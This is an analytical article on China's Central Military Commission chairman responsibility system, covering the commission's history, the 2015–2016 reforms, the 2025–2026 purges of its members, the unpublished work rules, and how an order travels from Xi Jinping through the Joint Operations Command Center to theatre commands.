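# The Central Military Commission chairman responsibility system and the command of AI-enabled forces in China

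## The party's army and the people who command it

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. The Central Military Commission (CMC) commands it, and the commission's chairman has the final say over the commission's work. Official texts call this arrangement the chairman responsibility system. Xi Jinping, who also leads the party and is state president, has been chairman since 2012. The PLA is building what it calls intelligentized forces, which rely on AI for sensing, planning and weapons. Its software for command, targeting and surveillance feeds the same chain of command, which the chairman heads.

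### One army, two commissions

The party founded its army in 1927, twenty-two years before it founded the People's Republic. *Xi consolidates military control* (AFP, Space War, 2016) notes that the PLA is still technically the party's force, not the state's. Recruits swear to obey the party's leadership. China's Ministry of National Defence commands no troops and mostly handles administration and relations with foreign militaries.

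A recent case shows how literally the party takes its ownership of the army. On 21 September 2026 the Politburo, the party's top policy-making body, approved the commission's reports on two generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. According to China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the same meeting expelled both men from the party and the military.

China formally has two Central Military Commissions, one for the party and one for the state. The party's Central Committee, which has some two hundred full members, chooses the party commission. The National People's Congress, China's parliament, elects the chairman of the state commission and approves his nominees for the other seats. Normally the same people sit on both. Zhang Shengmin, the commission's one remaining general, is vice chairman of both, according to his official résumé, Xinhua's *张升民同志简历*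 (2026).

China has had both a party and a state military commission since 1982. The 1954 constitution had made the head of state the commander of the armed forces, and the 1975 constitution gave command to the party chairman. The 1982 constitution created the state commission, which gave command of the army a place in state law, and the party kept control by filling both commissions with the same people.

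Because the party and state commissions have separate procedures, their membership can differ for a time. Beijing announced the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in January 2026, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). They lost their seats on the state commission only on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). For seven months, two generals under investigation remained members of the state's highest military body, though they were presumably not running the army. Formal authority, the right to give an order, can therefore be separate from effective control, the practical power to make people carry it out or to stop them.

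The chairmanship is also separate from the party leadership, although Xi holds both posts. Deng Xiaoping chaired the commission from 1981 to 1989, while other men served as the party's general secretary. Jiang Zemin kept the chair until 2004, two years after he gave up the party leadership.

### What the chairman, the vice chairmen and the members do

The political scientist Im Jaehwan (林載桓) (2025) points out in *中央軍事委員会に起きている「異変」* that the Central Military Commission has no standing committee and no collective leadership. Other party bodies in China ordinarily decide as a group, at least in principle. The commission's vice chairmen and members are serving officers whose role is to assist the chairman in making strategic judgements and policy decisions.

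In practice the vice chairmen handle daily business, though the rules require them to refer major matters upward. An ordinary member usually heads one of the commission's departments or the defence ministry. A promotion ceremony in Beijing on 3 July 2026 showed the difference in rank. Xi had signed the order promoting two officers to full general. Zhang Shengmin, as vice chairman, presided and read the order aloud, and Xi then handed over the certificates as the heads of the commission's departments watched, according to CCTV News's *中央军委举行晋升上将军衔仪式* (2026).

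### The reorganization of 2015–2016

Until 2015 the commission commanded most of the troops through four general departments, which ran staff work, political work, logistics and armaments. Their heads had seats on the commission. Together the departments also served as the headquarters of the ground forces, so the same generals advised the chairman and managed the largest part of the army.

Xi began to take this structure apart at the end of 2015, in what Im calls the largest reorganization of the PLA since the founding of the People's Republic. In January 2016 he dissolved the general departments and divided their work among fifteen smaller bodies inside the commission. Strictly these are seven departments, three commissions and five offices, though "the fifteen departments" is the usual shorthand. Four of them matter most for the question of who controls the army:

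- the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations;
- the Political Work Department, which looks after party organization and political education;
- the Discipline Inspection Commission, which investigates officers;
- the CMC General Office, the secretariat that handles the commission's documents and the chairman's military business.

In February 2016 Xi presented flags to the officers leading five new theatre commands, which replaced seven military regions and came directly under the commission. Each directs joint operations, which combine ground, sea, air and missile forces, in its own part of China and the areas beyond it. The services continued to recruit, train and equip the troops. A Joint Operations Command Center in Beijing connects the commission to the theatres.

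The purpose of the reform is open to interpretation. A military analyst quoted at the time by the Global Times, a newspaper close to the party, expected it to strengthen the commission by "preventing cliques within the armed forces". Im thinks that Xi's personal authority drove the reform, and that the chairman responsibility system helped him head off discontent and resistance in the ranks. Neither interpretation proves that the cliques disappeared. Most of the first theatre commanders had commanded one of the old regions, so in 2016 the command structure had changed much more than the people in it.

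### Committees and commissars

Below the commission, commanders are supposed to share authority with political officers and party committees. Each unit from the regiment upward has a party committee and two leading officers of equal standing, the military commander and the political commissar. The commissar usually serves as the committee's secretary and the commander as his deputy. The committee decides important questions collectively, and then the commander carries out the military decisions and the commissar the political ones. In an emergency, they may act first and answer to the committee afterwards. A company, the smallest unit with such a structure, has a party branch instead of a committee and a political instructor instead of a commissar.

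This is a real obstacle for an officer who wants to misuse his unit, because he would need the help, or at least the silence, of the commissar and probably of several committee members. The safeguard can still fail, because a commander and commissar work side by side for years and can become allies.

Discipline inspectors are another check, and the party has made them more independent of the political officers, who used to manage personnel and enforce discipline themselves. In Im's account, that arrangement helped the army keep some autonomy. Regulations revised in 2021 took discipline inspection and the work of the military's political and legal committees out of the political officers' system. Im infers that the change was meant as a step towards hollowing out that system and tightening Xi's own hold.

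The result is a lopsided design. Committees decide in the regiments, divisions and theatres, and at the very top one man does.

### Seven seats, two people

When Xi first took the chair, the commission had eleven members: Xi, two vice chairmen (one from the operational side of the army and one from the political side), the heads of the four general departments, the commanders of the navy, the air force and the missile force, and the defence minister. In 2017 Xi cut the number to seven. The service commanders lost their seats, and the head of discipline inspection gained one. Im judges that this made the commission much less of a place where differing opinions and information from around the army came together.

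After the 2022 party congress, the commission again had seven members. The table gives their posts, as listed by Im, and what has happened since.

| Person | Position in 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | In office |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled in September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman, former commander of the Eastern Theatre Command | Dismissed and expelled by October 2025 |
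| Li Shangfu | Member, head of equipment development; defence minister from March 2023 | Dismissed and expelled by October 2025 |
| Liu Zhenli | Member, chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled in September 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Member, director of the Political Work Department | Dismissed and expelled by October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Member, secretary of the Discipline Inspection Commission | Vice chairman since October 2025 |

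Xi had already purged two former vice chairmen and two sitting members of the commission in his first five years, according to CSIS's *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*.

Zhang Shengmin, the survivor, rose through political work in the missile force. He was a political commissar when he joined the commission in 2017, which surprised observers, according to The Strategist's *CCP’s Fourth Plenum did little to ease China’s internal military turmoil*. He was still the army's chief corruption investigator when the party made him vice chairman, as Caixin's *China Promotes Military Graft Buster to Top Leadership Post* (2025) reported. Xi gave the job of running the military's discipline commission to Zhang Shuguang in July 2026, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese President Xi Jinping appoints new military anti-corruption chief* (2026). Zhang Shengmin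 remains a deputy secretary of the party's central discipline commission.

The Central Committee had a chance to fill the empty seats when it met from 26 to 29 October 2026. The official text, People's Daily Online's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), puts attendance at 162 full members and 117 alternates. The meeting confirmed 33 expulsions from the party, those of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli among them, and raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, according to Caixin's *五中全会人事调整一览* (2026). It added nobody to the commission. That left him as its only member besides Xi, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). (A summary of an article from the magazine The Diplomat, IANS's *Empty seats at China’s plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), gives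 three filled posts besides Xi's. That fits neither the other reports nor its own description of Zhang as the sole remaining vice chair.)

News reports from early November mention no new appointment. Mei (梅) (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *全军学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神宣讲首场报告会举行*, that on 9 November Zhang Shengmin, still with the title of vice chairman, urged the troops to implement the chairman responsibility system. Xi is likely to rebuild the commission at the 2027 party congress, according to The Diplomat.

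Why Xi has waited to fill the seats is unknown, and explanations differ. The Diplomat attributes the delay to a shortage of candidates, because the purges have left too few full generals to choose from and any newcomer has to be clean. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) notes that Xi had passed up earlier chances to fill seats and suggests he may want more time to vet candidates. Hung Yao-nan of Tamkang University in Taiwan rejects the shortage explanation and thinks Xi is leaving seats vacant on purpose, so that he alone makes the decisions of a collective body. Zhan (詹) (2026) reported Hung's view in *習近平大權恐生變？* on the day the plenum closed.

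The July promotions are weak evidence against the view that a shortage of trusted generals alone explains the empty seats. Zhang Shuguang became a full general and took over a post whose previous holder had sat on the commission since 2017, but he still got no seat in October. He is only one case, though, and was only months into the job, so caution would explain his case just as well. The explanations are also compatible, since a leader who is short of trusted generals and doesn't need their votes has little reason to fill the seats quickly.

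A nearly empty commission has some precedent. After Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, purges left only a few vice chairmen in place until 1975, and substitute bodies, an office conference and a leading group, linked Mao to the army. Im, who wrote when the commission had four members rather than today's two, argues that a small membership alone does not make it dysfunctional while the chairman is well, because he makes the decisions anyway. But Im worries about workload, because the reforms gave the commission more departments to manage as its leadership was shrinking. He doubts that even four people could gather information, make decisions and supervise the whole organization efficiently.

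### Factional capture

Factional capture here means that a group within the elite gains control of the armed forces against the will of the lawful chairman, or in his absence. It differs from corruption, since a general who sells promotions damages the army without taking it over. Capture also does not require a coup, because the group need not remove anyone from office. The PLA's newspaper presented the expulsion of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli as the end of a political danger, according to *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Such an accusation from the winning side does not establish that anyone attempted a capture.

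Capture can happen in three ways, illustrated here with hypothetical examples. A group can seize the chain of command, as when several senior staff officers send orders to the theatre commands in the commission's name and the theatres obey. It can control the chairman himself, as when aides and guards isolate him while he is sick and bring him only the papers they want him to sign. Or it can block his orders, as when a theatre commander and his commissar acknowledge an instruction to move troops but do not carry it out. In the last two cases the chairman keeps his full formal authority but loses effective control, and outsiders might take some time to notice.

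Who would command the army in Xi's absence matters more than it used to. China's constitution provides for the vice president to succeed a president who dies in office, but it names no successor to the chairman of the military commission. Im warns that if control of the army has become highly personal and the chairman is suddenly gone, civilian leaders might compete for the army and split it. With the membership as it stood after the October plenum, Zhang Shengmin would be the only member left on the commission without Xi.

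Giving the chairman the final say, and placing the army's AI systems under him in a single chain of command, could make it harder for a faction to take control of the PLA. It could instead leave that control to the few offices and technical staff between the chairman and his forces.

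## What the chairman responsibility system requires

Chinese law covers the chairman responsibility system in one short clause, which provides that the Central Military Commission practises it. Nearly all the detail is in rules that Xi Jinping and his officials have written since 2012, few of which they have published in full. Holly Snape, who teaches politics at the University of Glasgow, reconstructed the system in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* from published documents, official press interviews, news reports and Chinese academic articles. She wrote it shortly after Beijing announced the investigation of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli.

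The English name is a little misleading, because the Chinese word *fuze* (负责) means that the chairman is in charge of the commission's work, not that anyone can hold him accountable for it. The party's word for accountability is *zeren* (责任), which Snape notes applies to the people at each level who must carry out the system.

### One clause, then a rulebook

The clause dates from the 1982 state constitution and applies to the state commission. The premier heads the State Council, China's cabinet, under the same formula, so the wording was an ordinary way to give the head of a body the power to decide. On paper, the commission's chairman is also responsible to the National People's Congress, which can remove him.

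The party charter had no such clause for another thirty-five years, which mattered whenever the chairmanship changed hands. After a party congress appoints a new leadership, four to six months pass before the parliament elects the state commission. During that time, different men can chair the two commissions. Hu Jintao took over the party commission in September 2004, but Jiang Zemin chaired the state commission until March 2005. Hu then stayed on as chairman of the state commission for four months after Xi took over the party commission in November 2012.

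Snape asks what would have happened if the state and party chairmen had disagreed in a crisis. An officer looking for a legal text would have found a clause that put the state chairman in charge, but no equivalent for the party chairman. The 2017 party congress added one. In the bilingual version in China Daily's *党的中央军事委员会 the Central Military Commission of the Party* (2021), the chairperson "assumes overall responsibility over the work of the Commission". Snape thinks this closed the gap, but the new clause doesn't settle which chairman prevails when different people hold the two posts. Officers would have to fall back on the principle that the party commands the army, which favours the party chairman.

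The practical detail is in the CMC Work Rules, an internal regulation that the commission has not published. Xi's commission revised the rules at its first executive meeting, in November 2012, and wrote the chairman responsibility system into them. Snape relies on Ou Jianping, who cited the rules in a 2018 article in the journal China Leadership Science. Ou's account is the main evidence for what the rules contain, but the commission seems to have revised them again right after the 2017 congress, so some of what he reports may be newer than November 2012.

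### What needs the chairman's approval

According to Ou, the chairman must approve the commission's "major items". They include:

- troop operations and command;
- the appointment and removal of senior officers, and those rewards and punishments that the commission decides;
- significant changes to the army's organization and staffing;
- the military budget and final accounts, spending on major projects and the disposal of major assets;
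- the research, development and import of major weapons and equipment;
- major military activities and important exchanges with foreign militaries.

The chairman must also review and sign every official document that the commission issues in its own name. Even if a matter is too small to count as a major item, any document that settles it in the commission's name must go to the chairman through the CMC General Office. As Ou reports it, the rule does not cover documents that a department such as the Joint Staff Department issues under its own name. The PLA has about two million people on active duty, and Xi also runs the party and the state, so he must be signing many documents that he has not examined closely.

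The list does not mention software. A large command system built on AI would presumably go to the chairman as major equipment or a major project. The reported wording leaves unclear whether a later change to the system, such as a retrained model or new access rights, would also go to him.

The rules for the vice chairmen are mostly restrictions. They cannot hold an executive or enlarged meeting of the commission unless the chairman approves both the meeting and its agenda. The chairman either chairs the meeting or delegates a vice chairman to do so. Vice chairmen and ordinary members also need his approval to leave Beijing to inspect troops.

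This is a large change from the 1990s. Kou Chien-wen, a political scientist at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, recounts in *Xi Jinping in Command* (2017) that after 1992 two elderly generals, Liu Huaqing and Zhang Zhen, presided over the commission's regular meetings to help Jiang with daily military affairs.

The restrictions are meant to make it harder for a vice chairman to gather support against one of Xi's reforms. He cannot put the reform on the agenda, call a meeting about it or tour the theatre commands to sound out their generals without first telling Xi. But the rules that Ou describes govern formal channels, which a conspirator would avoid anyway. A vice chairman can still make phone calls, and generals from the theatres can still visit him in Beijing.

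### Requests, inspections and information

The chairman's approval is of little use if nobody carries out the decision or if he bases it on bad information. In 2014 the commission issued opinions, a type of Chinese regulatory document, on the system's three working mechanisms: requesting instructions and reporting back, supervision and inspection, and information services.

Kou explains the need for them as a principal–agent problem. The chairman (the principal) delegates work to the generals (his agents), who know more than he does about the work and their own performance, and who may want different things. Deng Xiaoping, a civilian with a war record, could manage his generals despite this problem. Jiang, Hu and Xi became chairman without combat experience, and Jiang and Hu lacked good ways to monitor or punish their subordinates.

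To see how the mechanisms are meant to work together, suppose the chairman orders all five theatre commands to move their reserve fuel to new sites within a year.

**Requesting instructions and reporting back** starts with the party committee of each theatre. If the best site belongs to a civilian ministry, the committee must ask a designated higher party body what to do, wait for the answer, act on it and then report the result. The party has long used this procedure throughout the government, and Xi revived and strengthened it. It keeps the leadership informed of what is happening below and makes it harder for a subordinate to claim afterwards that he misunderstood.

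**Supervision and inspection** is carried out by people from outside the theatre's chain of command, who compare what the command has done with what the chairman ordered and make it correct any difference. James Mulvenon's *The Yuan Stops Here* describes this part of the system, drawing on a PLA Daily commentary of January 2015. If someone delays or obstructs an instruction, inspectors are supposed to find the source of the resistance and remove it.

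**Information services** supply the chairman with material for his next decision. The commission wants more reporting channels and better rules for using them, and it wants staff to verify reports and select the useful ones. In the fuel example, the chairman might learn from a logistics report, separate from the theatre's own account, that half the new tanks leak. Because staff choose which reports he sees, he may still not get an accurate picture.

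Chinese officials call the result a closed circuit, since orders go down and reports on them come back up. Requests and inspections can work against each other. Snape points out that too many requests for instructions create logjams, and a cautious officer has good reason to send more. Inspectors then have to distinguish a commander who is obstructing orders from one who is afraid to act and is waiting for an answer.

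### How the party enforces it

In early November 2017, weeks after the party congress, the commission issued an Opinion that set out requirements for every level of the armed forces. Mulvenon quotes it at length in a later article, *The Cult of Xi and the Rise of the CMC Chairman*. Much of the Opinion concerns loyalty. It requires the whole army to obey Chairman Xi, answer to him and enable him to "feel assured".

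In 2018 the commission issued a package of regulations on supervision and accountability and sent six teams on a special inspection tour devoted to the chairman responsibility system. Under the new rules, failing to comply is a punishable offence, and Snape observes that this applies to the spirit of the principle as well as to its procedures. An officer cannot check whether he has honoured the spirit of the chairman's authority in the way he can check whether he has filed a report on time. Snape adds that questioning one of Xi's military reforms could count as a basic form of disloyalty.

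In 2020 the party issued regulations on party building in the military, meaning the organization and discipline of party bodies there. In an official interview translated by CSIS, the military's political department said that the reorganization had created new problems and that party work needed an overall design. One problem concerned the new theatre commands. The regulations recognized their party committees as a distinct type of party organization and specified whom each committee answers to and directs during "battle tasks". The party can thus change its lines of authority for a particular mission so that they match the military's.

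The discipline inspectors have also gained reach. Tang (2025), in *Latest PLA Anti-Corruption Campaign Enhances Xi Jinping's Control Over the Military*, describes a campaign that centralizes power over disciplinary work while delegating responsibility for it to lower levels. On 3 December 2026, Xinhua reported that the commission had issued new measures for selecting and appointing army personnel. The chairman already has the final say on senior posts.

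It is hard to know how well the enforcement works. Zhang Youxia was a vice chairman of the commission in 2018, when the six teams checked on the system, and he kept the post for more than seven more years. If he was undermining the system then, the inspectors missed it or kept quiet. Or he may have begun later, or done nothing that an inspection of procedures would detect.

### What it is not

Official writers often mention the system together with the party's absolute leadership of the army, the principle that the PLA obeys only the Communist Party. The chairman responsibility system specifies who exercises that leadership, and party documents call it the fundamental mechanism for realizing the principle. According to Kou's summary, the 2015 PLA Daily commentary described unified command by the chairman as the core of the party's leadership of the army.

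The chairman's control of the army can still diverge from the party's. If a chairman ignored the rest of the party leadership, the army would be complying fully with the responsibility system while the party as an organization lost control of the army. Im Jaehwan (who writes in English as Jaehwan Lim) believes that Xi has moved some way in this direction. In *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?*, he argues that Xi's reforms have left the party committees and commissars largely unchanged while making control of the army more personal, which he thinks compromises the party's control. He also suggests that the new emphasis on the chairman responsibility system may be rhetoric that does little for the party's institutional authority.

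The system also differs from the collective decision-making that binds lower party committees, since the chairman needs nobody's agreement. He may listen to the commission's members. According to a well-connected observer cited by Mulvenon, around 2017 Xi came to the commission's building at least twice a week, and more often during the reforms. The observer also said that some plans were Xi's own proposals, which the members merely passed.

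The American president is also a commander-in-chief, but the American constitution divides military power. Li Sheng (2018), in *美国宪制中的军政关系*, describes divisions between legislature and executive, between the federation and the states, and between the standing army and the militia, though he adds that the executive has gained power over time. Congress declares war and votes the money, and the Senate confirms senior officers. In China one man, the chairman, approves the operations, the generals and the budget before they leave the commission. The National People's Congress votes on defence spending as part of the state budget, but it has never rejected a budget.

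The president also has civilian staff in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the National Security Council to watch the generals for him. Kou found no Chinese counterpart that exercises effective civilian control on the leader's behalf, although he thinks a national security commission that Xi set up in 2014 has narrowed the army's freedom to act alone. Chinese law also sets no term limit for the chairman, whereas a president is limited to two terms.

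### Jiang Zemin's last two years

In November 2002 Jiang Zemin handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao but remained chairman of the Central Military Commission, even though he was no longer a member of the Central Committee. Until 1987 the party charter had required the commission's chairman to come from the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. Dropping that requirement allowed Deng, and later Jiang, to remain chairman.

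This arrangement complied with the 1982 clause, since Jiang chaired the commission and was in charge of it. But Hu, who led the party, was only a vice chairman of the commission, so officers could reasonably wonder who spoke for the party if the two men differed. Kou reports that by mid-2004 senior party and military figures disagreed over whether Jiang should go, and that the generals Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou backed him. Jiang resigned reluctantly that September, saying it was necessary and most appropriate for one person to head the party, the state and the military.

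Snape argues that Xi has used the chairman responsibility system to discredit any such division of power. By her count, the party had two leaders of this kind for more than a third of the time between 1981 and when Xi took power. Today's doctrine allows only one person to represent the party's will to the army, and she considers the practice of one person holding both posts almost institutionalized.

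Holding both posts is still only a norm, however, because the charter does not require the chairman to be the party's general secretary. Xi could retire as party leader and remain chairman, as Jiang did. This would be awkward given Xi's own doctrine, but the legal texts would not prevent it.

### Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou

Jiang had brought Guo and Xu onto the commission in 1999, partly, Kou thinks, to keep his influence over the army after stepping down. Under Hu they were vice chairmen and the most important men in the PLA. Guo was in charge of building up and commanding the forces, and Xu was in charge of political work and of assessing and assigning officers. An ambitious colonel therefore had much more reason to please the two vice chairmen than to please Hu.

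Deng had designed the commission to prevent this. In 1992 he worried that Yang Baibing, the commission's secretary-general, might intervene in politics once Deng was dead or incapacitated. Deng had him removed from his military posts, and the party abolished the office of secretary-general. Liu Huaqing and Zhang Zhen became vice chairmen together so that no single officer would grow too powerful. But two vice chairmen check each other only while they are rivals. Guo and Xu cooperated, and Chinese commentators later joked about a "vice-chairman responsibility system". Kou concludes, partly from press reports, that the two men reduced Hu to a figurehead.

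Investigators went after Xu Caihou in 2014 and Guo Boxiong in 2015. Both had taken bribes for promotions, and Kou also mentions a reported plot to replace Xi. The political charge was that they had hollowed out and weakened (虚化弱化) the chairman responsibility system by monopolizing power and using it without restraint. Xu Qiliang, by then a vice chairman himself, still repeated the condemnation in 2019 and cited their cases to argue for complete and effective mechanisms.

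It is less clear whether Hu's vice chairmen broke a rule at the time. Snape reports that researchers explain their autonomy in two ways: either the chairman delegated the power to them, or they felt loyal to Jiang, who had promoted them. If Hu delegated the power, he used his final say to give much of it away, and nothing in the 1982 clause forbade that. Snape argues that the party readily applies its standards retroactively, so conduct that was legitimate in 2005 can be an offence in 2015. Following the current rules with permission may therefore not protect a vice chairman under Xi later.

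The case is also the best evidence that the constitutional clause alone was never enough to give the chairman effective control. Hu had the same formal authority under the 1982 text as Xi has, but he lacked that control. The approvals, travel permits and inspections of the Xi era are an attempt to supply it.

### The charge that two generals "trampled" on the system

On the afternoon of 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced the investigation of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. That evening the army's newspaper, PLA Daily (2026), published an editorial accusing the two men of having 严重践踏破坏军委主席负责制, and ran it on its front page the next morning. Snape translates the phrase as "seriously trampling on and harming the Chairman Responsibility System". Jiang Chenglong (2026), in *‘Zero tolerance’ in anti-graft war*, translated it in the state newspaper China Daily as "trampling on and undermining".

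The phrase was one of several accusations in the editorial, which also said that Zhang and Liu had betrayed the trust of the party leadership, encouraged political and corruption problems that weakened the party's hold on the army, damaged the authority of the commission's leadership and harmed combat capability. The editorial cited no date, order or meeting for any of these accusations.

ISDP's *When Loyalty Becomes Liability* compares this language with earlier statements about purged members of the commission and finds "trampled" notably stronger than "undermined", the word used about Guo and Xu. "Trampled" suggests open contempt, and ISDP infers that the leadership saw the case less as ordinary graft than as a challenge to central authority.

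Other analysts read the case differently. Jamestown Foundation's *More Information Links Zhang Youxia’s Purge to 2027 Preparations* argues from the January editorial and later PLA Daily articles that Zhang had disagreed with Xi over how to develop the military. In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow examined the biographies of purged officers and found more support for the view that Xi is mostly cleaning up the corruption-prone parts of the army. His evidence concerns the purges as a whole, though, and Zhang and Liu, who were at the very top, could be exceptions. Snape declines to guess what the two men did.

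Eight months later, when the party expelled the two men, the official announcement of 21 September did not mention the chairman responsibility system. It accused them of forming cliques, being disloyal and dishonest to the party, and taking huge sums to help others win promotion. It also mentioned improper gifts, neglect of duty and a failure to control relatives and staff. This omission alone proves little, because the announcement sorts the offences under the standard headings of party discipline, such as political, organizational and work discipline.

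The 23 September editorial in PLA Daily, the army newspaper, reuses whole clauses from January, including those on corruption and combat capability. It omits the clauses about trampling and about the authority of the commission's leadership. It mentions the chairman responsibility system only near the end, in the routine formula that urges soldiers to implement it.

The editors' reason for dropping the accusation is unknown. Investigators may have found bribes and cliques but no specific act of defiance, or the leadership may not have wanted to repeat that a vice chairman had been able to trample on the sitting chairman's authority. The bribery charge may also overlap with the dropped accusation, since a general who sells senior promotions is selling decisions that belong to the chairman. The January wording is poor evidence of a concrete breach of the Work Rules and better evidence of how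 Xi's officials wanted the army to understand the purge in its first days.

### A set of rules or one man's rule

Mulvenon, among the first foreign analysts to write about the system, saw it mainly as a way for Xi to gather power. He noted that the phrase had suddenly appeared in the military press in late October 2014, just before a major conference on political work, and had since turned up in more than a hundred articles. The constitutional clause was by then thirty-two years old, and Mulvenon asked why officials were only now talking about the system if it had kept the country stable all that time, as the army newspaper claimed. He argued that Xi wanted actual control of the army during a disruptive anti-corruption campaign, and wanted to look stronger than Jiang and Hu.

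By late 2017 Mulvenon had more evidence. Officials were calling Xi *lingxiu*, a word for "leader" with echoes of Mao, and a circular from the Central Military Commission told the army never to worry him. Mulvenon warned that the system could give Xi a reason to keep control of the military after 2022, against the custom of retirement. He gave a US congressional commission much the same account in January 2022, in the testimony *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress*, and Xi did stay on. In 2017 Mulvenon also wondered whether such constant demands for obedience might make officers suspect that Xi's authority was weak.

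Snape does not deny that the system serves Xi, but she objects to treating it as a slogan about who is in charge. Over thirteen years he has issued and revised dozens of documents, which a personality cult would hardly have required. She thinks formal rules matter to Xi because they shape informal behaviour, and can hinder him as well as help him. She therefore doubts the common view that the purges have crippled decision-making at the top. That view assumes that the purged generals were crucial to decisions and could restrain the chairman. In her account, the rules had already reduced the generals' influence, and new reporting channels and a more direct line of command had taken over part of their work.

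The weak point of her argument, which she acknowledges, is the gap between the written rules and practice. A rule requiring staff to send up accurate information does not ensure that they do. Phillip Saunders, who directs research on the Chinese military at the US National Defense University, sees a similar gap in how Xi used his powers. In *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* (2026), he argues that Xi claimed the right to make all military decisions but for years continued to respect many of the army's institutional interests. The January purge made Saunders doubt that this restraint still holds.

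In 2015 Mulvenon thought it significant that the press discussed the system only in connection with political work and party control, and never with wartime command or promotions. If Ou is right, the Work Rules gave the chairman control of both, possibly as early as November 2012, and the press coverage Mulvenon relied on did not show the system's full scope.

The two readings are largely compatible, because a leader can build personal power by writing rules for his office. They differ most over what would happen under another chairman. If Mulvenon is right, much of the system's force comes from Xi himself, and a weaker successor could end up like Hu, whose vice chairmen bypassed him and ran the army. If Snape is right, even a weaker successor would inherit the approvals, the signing rule, the inspectors and an officer corps trained to use them. A chairman installed by a faction would inherit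 them too, as would the aides of a chairman too ill to read what he signs.

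## How an order travels from the chairman to the forces

An order signed by Xi has full formal authority under the rules, but ships don't move until other officers have turned it into instructions, sent it on, checked that it is genuine and acted on it. Each of these officers has a little effective control over the result. A staff officer has no right to cancel the chairman's order, but he can have nearly the same effect by delaying it until the ships can't arrive in time.

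Outsiders have a fairly good organization chart of this chain, a second-hand account of what the chairman must approve, and very little information about working procedures. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who studies China's nuclear forces, explains in ChinaTalk's *China's Nuclear Shadow* that a military has to teach its own students, and that some Chinese bookstores, at least ten years ago, sold books showing what the PLA taught. Such books describe how the chain should work but can't show whether it works that way in practice, and books of that age predate the command structure that Xi created in 2016.

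### A conventional order, step by step

Suppose Xi wants a group of destroyers to patrol east of Taiwan. In this hypothetical example, the order follows the chain of command as researchers have pieced it together.

The Joint Staff Department probably writes the draft. Exovera's *PLA as Organization v3.0* (2024), the summary of a conference of PLA specialists, says the department has a planning and coordinating role in wartime, but that it drafts particular orders is an inference from that role. Xi's part is better documented. The Work Rules require his approval, and the CMC General Office sends him orders in the commission's name to sign. Anyone who handles the draft can delay it, and the drafters can also shape it, for instance by offering Xi three patrol plans and leaving out a fourth. Whether urgent orders follow this paper route is unknown. Xi could presumably give the order by video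 link and sign later.

Next, the Joint Operations Command Center (JOCC) sends the order to the Eastern Theatre Command. Liu, in *What is China's Joint Operations Command Centre and who's in charge?*, places the JOCC at the top of the combat chain of command. The theatre commands come directly beneath the commission, so it is safe to infer that the JOCC passes orders straight to them. Duty officers in Beijing would transmit the text, and their counterparts in the theatre's operations centre would acknowledge it. The theatre must have some way of confirming that an order is genuine, such as codes or a return call, but neither Exovera nor Snape describes one. A delay at this step would probably be noticed sooner than one during drafting, because officers at both ends would know when the message was sent and received.

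At the theatre headquarters, the commander and the political commissar receive the order, and their staff work out the times, routes, fuel and air cover. Exovera notes that the admiral who commands the theatre's navy is also a deputy commander of the theatre. The officer who has to supply the destroyers is therefore part of the headquarters that needs them. The commissar or the party committee could delay the order by asking for a discussion or by requesting further instructions from Beijing, which the reporting rules encourage.

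There is good evidence that a theatre can do this kind of work. The Eastern Theatre's operations centre led two large exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024, according to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). Coast guard ships joined the May exercise, and the October one practised coordination across several theatres. But little can be learned from these exercises about delay or refusal in a war, because nobody was jamming the radios and no commander had to fear losing his ships.

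The order finally goes through the theatre's navy to the destroyers. The navy's headquarters in Beijing is mostly outside this chain of command, since it has ceded most of its operational control to the theatres. How much control it keeps is uncertain, and the naval specialist at the conference considered the relations between navy headquarters, the theatres and the commission unclear and open to change. The navy also still trains and equips the crews, so a captain has reasons to care what its admirals think even when they have no formal authority over his patrol. He and his commissar are the last people who can delay the order, perhaps by reporting an engine fault that nobody ashore can check quickly. If they sail, they report back up the same chain.

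The theatres received their formal authority in 2016, years before they had much written guidance on how to use it. In November 2020, the PLA issued its first joint doctrine for them on a trial basis, replacing doctrine from 1999. The Department of War says the new doctrine covers command rights and responsibilities inside a theatre. In at least one revised course at China's National Defense University, officers must now work through three operations as a theatre commander.

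### The commander-in-chief of the JOCC

In April 2016 Xi appeared in public in camouflage battle dress with the JOCC's insignia, and Chinese media gave him a new title, commander-in-chief of the JOCC, according to Fox News' *China's Xi moves to take more direct command over military*. ChinaFile's *Xi Jinping's New Military Position* (2016) reported that images of the appearance filled China's news media.

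Snape notes that observers at the time regarded Xi's title of commander-in-chief of the JOCC as largely symbolic. Their view was reasonable, because Xi could already command every soldier in the PLA as chairman, so the title added nothing to his formal authority. It also put him in an odd place on the organization chart, since the JOCC then belonged to the Joint Staff Department, which answered to the commission he chaired.

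The JOCC seems to have left the department since then. Exovera's evidence is a shoulder patch that General He Weidong wore at a 2022 symposium on military reform. It appeared to be the patch of a JOCC belonging directly to the commission. The specialist who noticed it concluded that the centre now ranks alongside the commission's fifteen departments and offices. Snape also writes that the JOCC appears to have started answering only to the commission at some point before 2022. A patch is thin evidence for such a major change in command, and it doesn't show which officer runs the centre from day to day.

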